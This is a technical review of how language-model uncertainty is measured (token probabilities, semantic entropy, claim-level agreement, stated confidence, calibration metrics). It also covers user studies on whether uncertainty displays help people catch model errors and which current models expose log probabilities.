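Suppose the question is "Name a city in the UK" and every version of the model gives London and Leeds a probability of 0.5 each. The total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, is 0.69, and all of it comes from the question having more than one right answer. If the question is where someone was born, half the versions might be sure of London and the other half sure of Leeds. The averaged probabilities and the total are the same as before, but each version has an entropy of zero, so all the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

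On three sets of maths problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge identified wrong solutions better than the usual confidence measures. The method needs access to the model's parameters, and it can't detect an error that all the versions of the model share.

### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

A tool can get around the problem of wording by collecting several answers to the same question and comparing what they mean. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers at a temperature of 1 and sort them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement. The tool then calculates

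semantic entropy = −(P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + … )

where P₁ is the total probability of the answers in the first group, and so on. If the model's provider does not reveal probabilities, the tool can use each group's share of the answers instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version worked about as well.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and writes "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital of France is Paris" three times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.09, but grouping the answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of zero, since they all mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues also mention a question about the target of a cancer drug, to which a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. If it gives one answer six times and the other four times, each always in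 the same words, the entropy is 0.67 by either method. Without grouping, the model would seem less certain about the capital of France than about the drug's target.

In tests on 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, while entropy without grouping had an AUROC of 0.691. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models tested date from 2023.

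The grouping can go wrong. In one case, some answers gave the full launch date of a television service and others gave only the year. These answers were compatible, but the tool treated them as different and reported high uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues also say that the method detects only arbitrary errors, which vary from one run to the next. A model that repeats the same mistake every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

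### RELIC: agreement claim by claim

Long answers rarely match as a whole, even if they agree on most facts, so Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023), in *RELIC*, compare them one claim at a time. They first watched five people check answers in an OpenAI interface that showed token probabilities. Four participants looked at the probabilities but didn't think they were enough, and one noted that a low value could reflect a choice of wording, such as "footballer" or "football player". All five generated more answers to compare, but only up to five per question, because keeping track of more was too hard.

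RELIC automates this comparison. It splits the main answer into short claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?" It then looks for the answer to that question in the other samples and groups the replies by meaning. A small bar above each keyword shows how many samples support it (blue) or contradict it (orange). Empty space represents samples that do not answer the question. Clicking the keyword opens a list of the alternatives, each with its own bar, and selecting one shows the sentences it came from.

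One participant used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone. The bar above his birth year, 1936, was partly orange, and the list showed other years between 1920 and 1933. The participant kept 1936 because more than half of the samples supported it. Participants disagreed about details that most samples left out. One would delete them, while another would keep them if no sample contradicted them.

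In a separate test on biographies, with 20 extra samples for each, the share of supporting samples separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.856 for InstructGPT and 0.764 for ChatGPT, two early OpenAI models. For ChatGPT, an average of 62.5% of the samples supported a true claim, compared with 27.8% for a false one. Many true claims therefore have little support, often because the other samples mentioned different details.

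Cheng and colleagues also examined 300 claims that were labelled false but had unusually strong support. They found that 172 were true and that the dataset had mislabelled them. In 46 of the remaining 128, the model had consistently described the wrong person. Others contained wrong numbers or outdated facts, such as a footballer's former club. A user who relied on agreement between samples would accept these errors.

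### Stated confidence

The fourth source is the model's reply when the user asks how sure it is. This is the easiest source to obtain, and it works with any chatbot, for a single claim or a whole answer. The reply can be a percentage or a phrase such as "I think". But the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers. According to Shorinwa and colleagues, stated percentages mostly lie between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five.

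### What calibration measures

To check whether answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time, researchers usually sort the answers into bands of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share that were right|

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and stated a probability for each. The analysis covers 87 of these problems.

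| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The first band contributes (42/87) × 0.477 = 0.23 to the ECE, and the contributions from all five bands add up to 0.51. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 62%, but it solved 10% of the problems.

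The numbers were still useful for choosing between problems. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, compared with five of the other 70. These figures are rough because the model solved only nine problems. It also had to forecast its success before starting work, which is probably harder than judging a finished answer.

A score can also be well calibrated without separating correct answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. If a model is right on 70 of 100 questions and states 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the number can't help anyone find the 30 errors. A display meant to direct attention to errors needs a good AUROC, and it also needs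 good calibration if users have to decide whether a 10% risk is acceptable.

### How well the numbers track correctness

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared token probability with stated confidence for the same answers. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets. They also measured each answer's token probabilities in different contexts, including after the bare question and after the full prompt that had produced the answer.

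| Score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, but only when the researchers measured it after the original prompt. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was almost the same when they measured it after the bare question, but for the opposite reason. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question, usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, always too high. In eight of the 20 combinations, changing the context changed which score had the lower ECE, which may help to explain why earlier comparisons disagreed about which is better. Tools like LogitScope can analyse existing text, so a user can paste in an answer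 without the prompt that led to it. The resulting probabilities may then be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

There is less evidence for entropy. Zhang and colleagues report a strong link between their measures, all based on entropy, and correct answers in maths, but the LogitScope paper includes no such test.

Agreement between repeated answers can be a well-calibrated measure of confidence, depending on how the model was trained. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, using the share of answers with the most common meaning as the confidence score. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, nor were base models that reasoned step by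 step before answering.

Training to predict text may make a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right, because it removes easily corrected errors. If a model gave one meaning a 70% probability in cases where that meaning was right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, so training should lower it. This works only if the model can estimate at the start how likely it is to reach each answer, which is difficult when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Most people use instruction-trained models, often with step-by-step reasoning, so they should not read "eight out of ten samples agree" as an 80% chance of being right.

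Stated confidence varies greatly between models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while five models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last, at 0.367.

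The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so a good score could simply mean that a model answered most questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If its stated confidence had been 82.7% for every question, its score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The best models were also fairly well calibrated on a test with proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and much larger errors for other models.

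Good calibration on easy questions can be an accident, because a model that always states about 98% confidence will look well calibrated on any test where it gets about 98% of the answers right. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 102 questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 97.8%, but it was right only 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its stated confidence averaged only 89.3%.

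### From a bar to a heatmap

The three displays by Villavicencio and colleagues show the same medical answers from GPT-4o mini at different granularities. The coarsest is a horizontal bar for the whole answer, with a red part whose length represents the uncertainty the model stated.

A confidence bar is easy to read, but its meaning is unclear when an answer contains many claims. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). A display could reasonably report either number, but the user couldn't tell from either one which claim to check.

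The second display divides the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and draws them as linked boxes, each with its own uncertainty score. The software again calculates these scores by adjusting percentages that the model gives. The user can see that the general medical facts are fairly certain and that the doubt concerns one step. RELIC scores parts of a similar size, but it calculates its numbers from repeated answers and shows them in the running text.

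The third display is a heatmap of words based on token probabilities. Hovering over a word shows its exact score, and a slider sets the threshold below which words are not highlighted. The threshold keeps the screen readable but makes the choice of formula more important. At a threshold of 0.45, the three-token word from the start of this section would be highlighted if the tool used the product but not if it used the mean.

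A list of alternatives can show why an uncertainty score is high. If the other candidates for a token are synonyms, the user can ignore the highlight, but if they are different years, the date is worth checking. Token lists like the one in LLMbench often contain only fragments of words, whereas RELIC lists complete answers grouped by meaning. This takes more time and computing power because RELIC has to generate many extra answers.

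Verbal hedges need no special interface or legend. The model can attach "I'm not sure" to a single claim or to the whole answer. But a hedge has no fixed value, so readers can't tell whether "probably" in one answer means the same as "I think" in another. Shorinwa and colleagues add that models often use decisive wording even when their outputs are uncertain.

Villavicencio and colleagues used stated confidence for the bar and the linked claims but token probabilities for the heatmap. They consider this realistic because each level of detail has its own usual method. They also checked the answers by hand for obvious conflicts between the displays, such as a low score for the whole answer next to high scores for all of its claims. In practice, no one would remove these conflicts for a user who combined such displays. If people respond differently to the heatmap and the bar, the reason may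 be the source of the numbers as well as the size of the unit being scored.

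## Do uncertainty displays help people catch a model's errors?

To test uncertainty displays, researchers usually show people a mix of right and wrong answers from a model and record which ones they accept. In some of these experiments, people with a display accepted fewer wrong answers, but the display may only have made them more suspicious of everything the model wrote.

### How to measure reliance

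Researchers can tell whether people have become better at judging the model's answers, or just more suspicious of all of them, by measuring how often they agree with the model when it is right and how often they agree when it is wrong. Rejecting correct answers is called underreliance, and accepting wrong ones is called overreliance.

Suppose people accept 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and a new display lowers these rates to 60% and 20%. The display halves overreliance (accepting wrong answers) but doubles underreliance (rejecting right ones). If half of the model's answers are right, people make the correct decision 70% of the time with or without the display. If 80 out of 100 answers are right, the display reduces the number of correct decisions from 76 (64 right answers accepted and 12 wrong ones rejected) to 64 (48 and 16).

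An index called d′ ("d prime"), which psychologists use to study how well people detect signals, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general willingness to accept:

d′ = z(agreement when right) − z(agreement when wrong)

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. In the example, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 before the change and 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09 after it. The display has made people warier but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A d′ of 0 means people accept right and wrong answers equally often, while accepting 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones gives a d′ of about 2. The measure assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width, which is only roughly true.

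Most of the experiments below use as many wrong answers as right ones. This gives researchers enough data on how people respond to each, but it makes general suspicion look less harmful than it would be with a model that is usually right.

People may also agree with a model because they had already reached the same answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) therefore asks people for their own answer first and counts only the cases where the model's advice differs.

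### Highlights in computer code

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three short Python tasks, starting from a flawed attempt by Codex, an OpenAI model from the early 2020s. For one task, the interface highlighted the tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 0.69. For another, it highlighted the tokens that programmers were likely to edit, and for the third it highlighted nothing. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters over the three tasks.

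| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Programmers who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit over highlighting nothing. Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted (p = 0.003). Compared with no highlights, highlighting likely edits led them to add significantly fewer characters, but the gain in speed was just short of significant (p = 0.066). The ten-minute limit probably hides part of the difference in speed, since anyone who would have taken longer was counted as taking ten minutes. The share of tests passed did not differ significantly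 between conditions.

The two methods highlighted very different parts of the code. In a task that involved writing numbers in base 7, Codex's only serious mistake was adding a "0" to every result. The likely-edit method highlighted that character, while the probability method highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

Programmers responded to highlights on tokens likely to be edited, but much less to highlights on low-probability tokens. They left 53.5% of the likely-edit tokens unchanged without highlighting and 35.3% with it. For low-probability tokens, the share fell only from 76.8% to 73.9%. One participant saw so many low-probability highlights that they ignored them all.

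However, the edit predictor relied on existing corrections to the same code, which no real tool would have. Nine other programmers had corrected the three pieces of code, with six working on each, and the interface highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. The experiment therefore shows that good highlights are useful, but not how to produce them for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general predictor could learn from records of how programmers edit suggested code, but they did not build one.

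Good highlights can also make people stop too early. In the base 7 task, deleting the "0" made the program pass every test, but it still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted this version, about the same share as in the other groups. They took 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 without highlights and 9.05 with low-probability ones.

### Medical answers at three granularities

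A larger experiment compared the bar, the linked claims and the word heatmap from the previous section. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited 275 people in the United States and kept 192 after screening and attention checks. Each display was tested with 48 people, and another 48 had no display. Nearly all had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. They could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

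The table gives the share of the model's answers that people agreed with, and the resulting d′.

| Display | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.2% | 0.99 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 0.57 |
| Score for each claim | 81.6% | 50.6% | 0.89 |
| Colour for each word | 88.1% | 58.3% | 0.97 |

With word colouring, people agreed with the model more often than in the baseline, both when it was right (88.1% against 82.0%) and when it was wrong (58.3% against 47.2%). They were no better at telling the difference. The gap between the z values of the two rates, which measures that ability, was 0.97 with word colouring (z values of 1.18 and 0.21) and 0.99 in the baseline (0.92 and −0.07). The average of the two z values, which measures general willingness to accept, rose from 0.42 to 0.70.

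In the researchers' statistical model, overall agreement was 67.4% without a display and 73.0% with word colouring, a statistically significant rise. The d′ figures are less certain. Each percentage in the table rests on about 192 judgements, and if these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 would run from about −0.4 to +0.4. The paper's text also gives slightly different agreement rates from its table, which would make d′ 0.90 without a display and 1.02 with word colouring. The data therefore don't show an improvement in d′, but they don't rule out a moderate one. The low figure for the bar may also be due to chance, since the effect of the model's correctness on agreement did not differ significantly between the displays.

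None of the displays improved accuracy. It was 65.7% without a display, 64.8% with word colouring, 64.6% with claim scores and 61.7% with the bar, and these differences were not significant.

To explain why a display of doubt would make people agree more with the model, Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure people about individual words. A heatmap leaves most words of a fluent answer pale or unmarked, and a reader may take the unmarked words as approved. Some participants said the colours showed them where to look, while others called them "visual noise".

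Claim scores led people to consult sources less often. They clicked links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% at baseline, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often. They seem to have treated the diagram of claims as a check in itself. One participant who did not verify anything said that the AI had summarised all the key information.

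They searched more often when the model was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%). The difference was significant, unlike in the baseline group. The figures for links are harder to trust because they are inconsistent. The paper reports that this group clicked links for 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones, but there were equal numbers of each, so these rates cannot average 31.8%, the figure it also gives.

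The bar and the claim scores also lowered people's confidence in their final answers, from 4.25 at baseline to 4.09 with the bar and 3.96 with claim scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. Since accuracy stayed about the same, lower confidence was probably a small improvement. But a person who doubts a wrong answer and doesn't know how to check it will still get the question wrong. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and feeling very sure, but got only half of the questions right.

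The uncertainty scores may not have separated right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues balanced their eight questions by correctness and by the size of the uncertainty. If they balanced the two together, so that high uncertainty was as common with right answers as with wrong ones, even someone who read the displays perfectly could not have used them to find errors. They also chose not to correct the model's scores for overconfidence, to test what current systems would show.

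### Fewer errors accepted, and fewer right answers too

Bo and colleagues found the opposite shift, towards caution. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas and jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. One group got plain advice. A second got the same advice with a fixed request to verify it. A third saw uncertain tokens highlighted, in strong red for probabilities below about 0.37 and in pale pink for those between about 0.37 and 0.61. A fourth got arguments for an answer that was not named.

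The table shows how often people changed their LSAT answer to the one the model advised.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain tokens highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting significantly reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice, from 56% to 38% (p = 0.01). The share who followed right advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, but not significantly (p = 0.1). In the jar task, full adoption of good advice fell significantly, from 47% to 30%, while full adoption of bad advice fell from 32% to 23%. Measuring only overreliance would have missed the decline in people's use of good advice.

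People who saw highlights on the LSAT questions gained more confidence when they were wrong about whether to rely on the model or themselves than when they were right. They also rated the model's advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlights did.

The reminder to verify did best on the LSAT questions, even though the same sentence appeared under every piece of advice and so could not show people which advice was wrong. It may have made them read the arguments more closely. But this was the only significant result (p = 0.04) among the 12 such comparisons Bo and colleagues made, counting three ways of scoring the jar task. If the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 46% of the time.

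The highlights were unlikely to mark bad advice, because the researchers had GPT-4o write arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones. When a model argues for an answer it was given, its token probabilities mostly reflect how predictable the wording is, and are a poor guide to whether the model would have chosen that answer itself.

### Explanations that argue for the answer

Chatbots often show their reasoning instead of a score, which may also affect how readily people accept an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned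 25 cents for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right from wrong. People who saw the full reasoning were correct as often as people who saw both sides (60.4% of the time), and their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who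 saw no explanation (47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups).

The study is also small, with 25 people per group, so each rate in the table is based on about 100 judgements. Two groups shown the same thing could easily differ by seven points, the gap between 54.2% and 46.9%. People shown both sides accepted errors least often, and that display is worth testing in a larger study.

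Another comparison in the same study gives a stronger reason for concern. When people said that the model's full reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer, they accepted the answer more often but judged it correctly less often. They accepted 86.7% of these answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they said the reasoning had not helped, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

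### What people take "confidence" to mean

Even an accurate confidence score can fail to help people catch errors if they misunderstand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI chatbot users and found conflicting interpretations of confidence percentages. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so users didn't need to. Several switched between these interpretations during their interview. The sample is too small to show how common each interpretation is, but a user who takes "85%" to mean "verified" will check less than one who takes it as a 15% risk of error.

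Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people in the United States. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared alone or with a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble stating the confidence, source icons, or source icons with confident or cautious wording. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

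Participants rated the accuracy of answers labelled confident at 3.77 out of 5 and those labelled unconfident at 3.62. Their ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so a label that carried no information affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects are small. Even the wrong answers scored well above the middle of the scale, although they included advice to water a snake plant every day and a calculation that multiplied two numbers instead of dividing them.

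The type of indicator also affected trust slightly, but the differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People who know that an answer is wrong no longer need a confidence label, so this result is little evidence about whether a label could help beforehand. The experiment could not have shown that labels help people catch more errors, because it measured ratings rather than decisions and its labels were unrelated to whether the answers were right. Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one, which suggests that misplaced confidence reduces trust more.

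People can rely on an answer without a hedge as readily as on one that expresses certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions and only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on nearly 90% of replies that began with an expression of certainty, and on nearly 90% of those that began plainly, with words such as "The answer is". They looked up about 90% of replies that began with a hedge. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, most answers contained no expression of confidence unless the prompt asked for one, and 47% of the answers with confident wording were wrong.

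When a model words wrong answers confidently, people can keep making worse decisions about when to rely on it even after its wording becomes reliable. Other participants played 50 rounds in which they gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for looking up the answer instead. In one version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded. These players scored lower than players who had always seen reliable wording, including in the last 30 rounds, when the wording was reliable for everyone.

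Outside the laboratory, hedges seem to have a much weaker effect. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify people's replies to chatbots in 489,283 recorded exchanges. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of people asking for evidence or confirmation to people carrying on was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of people disputing the answer to people carrying on was 4% higher. Difficult questions may produce both hedges and follow-up questions, so the hedges may not be the cause. The records also don't show whether anyone caught an error, or checked an answer without telling the chatbot. In a survey of 1,000 chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that searching online was the most common way to check an answer and asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common.

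### The more favourable results

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), an early success, coloured each word of a text by how highly a language model ranked it among the possible next words: green for the top ten, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. The colours raised the rate at which people detected machine-written text from 54% to 72%. Text generators tend to choose highly ranked words, while human writers more often choose surprising ones, so a text that is almost entirely green is suspicious. Word probabilities suited this task because readers were looking for predictable text rather than false statements. The result dates from the time of GPT-2 and does not show that the colours would work on text from current models.

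Highlighting has also helped with errors of fact. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) found that when people used a language model to research a purchase, highlighting based on the model's confidence made them more likely to spot wrong information and improved their decisions. Bo and colleagues modelled their own highlights on earlier work of this kind, which they describe as reducing overreliance in information search. Shoppers compare specific facts, such as a product's measurements. There are few ways to write a number, so a low probability is more likely to mean that the model is unsure of the fact rather than the wording, and the user can look the fact up.

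Words may work better than colours in some cases. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions with answers from an AI search engine. As Villavicencio and colleagues report, answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong, while impersonal statements of uncertainty were less effective. Villavicencio and colleagues followed Kim's approach when choosing questions and measures, but their uncertainty bar for the whole answer had no such benefit. A hedge at the start of an answer is hard to miss and needs no explanation, whereas several participants in the Villavicencio study complained that they did not know where the uncertainty scores came from.

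*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that people can use a model's confidence. In the study, 301 people estimated the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o were right. The first 122 people saw the models' usual explanations, which did not convey the models' own token-based confidence. That confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while people's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing.

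The other 179 people saw answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Their estimates followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the estimates of people who had seen the usual explanations. The improvement was clear for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate for PaLM 2. Nobody in the experiment saw consistently matched wording, so the analysis only simulates such a system. People using a real one might trust the wording even more after finding it reliable, or they might stop noticing it.

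Knowing which answers were doubtful did not help people find better ones. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their accuracy did not improve when the wording matched the model's confidence. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Why some displays work

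The most important difference between these displays is how well their scores predict errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a display marks 24 for checking. If the marks cover 16 of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones, a user who checks everything marked will find 16 errors. If the marks are placed at random, the same work will find about five. Changing the display's colours or granularity cannot make up for this difference.

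This explains much of the contrast in the programming study, where the same people used the same interface with two sets of highlights, one based on corrections to the code and the other on token probabilities. Only the highlights based on corrections showed any sign of helping. The same point explains why token probabilities could help people using GLTR but not programmers.

A display must also give people information they don't already have. In the medical study, the baseline group had web access but no display, and its d′ of 0.99 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 if the bell-curve assumption behind d′ holds. These people could separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the models' confidence did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the questions and models were different. People who judged answers from the explanation alone had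 an AUROC of only about 0.6, so a score had much more room to help them. A display that discourages people from searching, as the claim scores did, may replace a better source of information with a worse one.

Whether a warning helps also depends on what the user can do about it. A programmer can rerun the code, and a shopper can look up a measurement. But someone warned that the model is unsure about an advanced physics question may have no better answer. The warning then helps only if they can leave the question open or ask an expert, and most of these experiments required an answer.

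Researchers could make their results much easier to interpret by reporting the AUROC of the displayed scores on the questions they use, next to the AUROC or d′ of the people who saw them. If the scores have an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level, an experiment in which the display doesn't help can't show whether people could use a better score. Steyvers and colleagues report both, and their comparison shows that the models had useful information that their explanations failed to convey.

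## Which current models can be inspected this way?

Input editors and displays based on repeated answers or stated confidence need only the ability to send prompts, so they work on any model that the public can use. A heatmap of token probabilities needs log probabilities, which the company running the model has to return with the answer. An attention view needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can use one only on open-weight models.

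### Editing prompts for closed models

Developers reach closed models through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. Editing prompts this way is still easy, but some settings that inspection tools rely on are no longer available. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* guide states that Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature below 1. Users of these models can't set the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness or compare temperatures as LLMbench does. Instead, they have to run each prompt many times.

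Collecting repeated responses is cheap if the prompts and responses are short. The earlier comparison of an edit with 19 harmless rewordings needed 630 responses. If each prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 500, including any reasoning, they would cost about $3.40 in total with GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.17 with GPT-6 Luna at OpenAI's listed prices. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before each answer would cost many times more. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes a trial feature that returns several responses to one request and charges for the prompt only once.

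The model can also change during a comparison. OpenAI offers developers the model currently in ChatGPT as "chat-latest" and replaces it regularly, for example on 7 October 2026. If someone ran the original prompt on 6 October and the edited one on 8 October, the replacement could explain any difference between the answers.

### Which models return log probabilities

The most capable closed models mostly don't return log probabilities. GPT-6 Astra never does. For the rest of the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol.

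| Models | Log probabilities | Temperature below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | only with reasoning off |
| Claude 4.7 and later | no | no |
| Gemini 3.x | no | yes, at least up to 3.5 Flash |

The entry for Gemini is based on a forum post. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer called J_Kvt asked why these models returned no log probabilities when the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that 3.x models no longer return them, by design. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user reported that log probability requests to preview versions of two 3.x models had worked until that day. Google Cloud's reference page still describes a setting that returns up to 20 candidates per token,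 but it doesn't name the models that support it.

For Claude, the evidence comes from Anthropic's compatibility guide, which covers only software written for OpenAI's models. The guide refers developers to Anthropic's own API for several missing features, but not for log probabilities. Software that requests them gets an empty field and no error message. A heatmap tool that doesn't check for this could show an answer with no highlights, and a reader might think the model was sure of every word.

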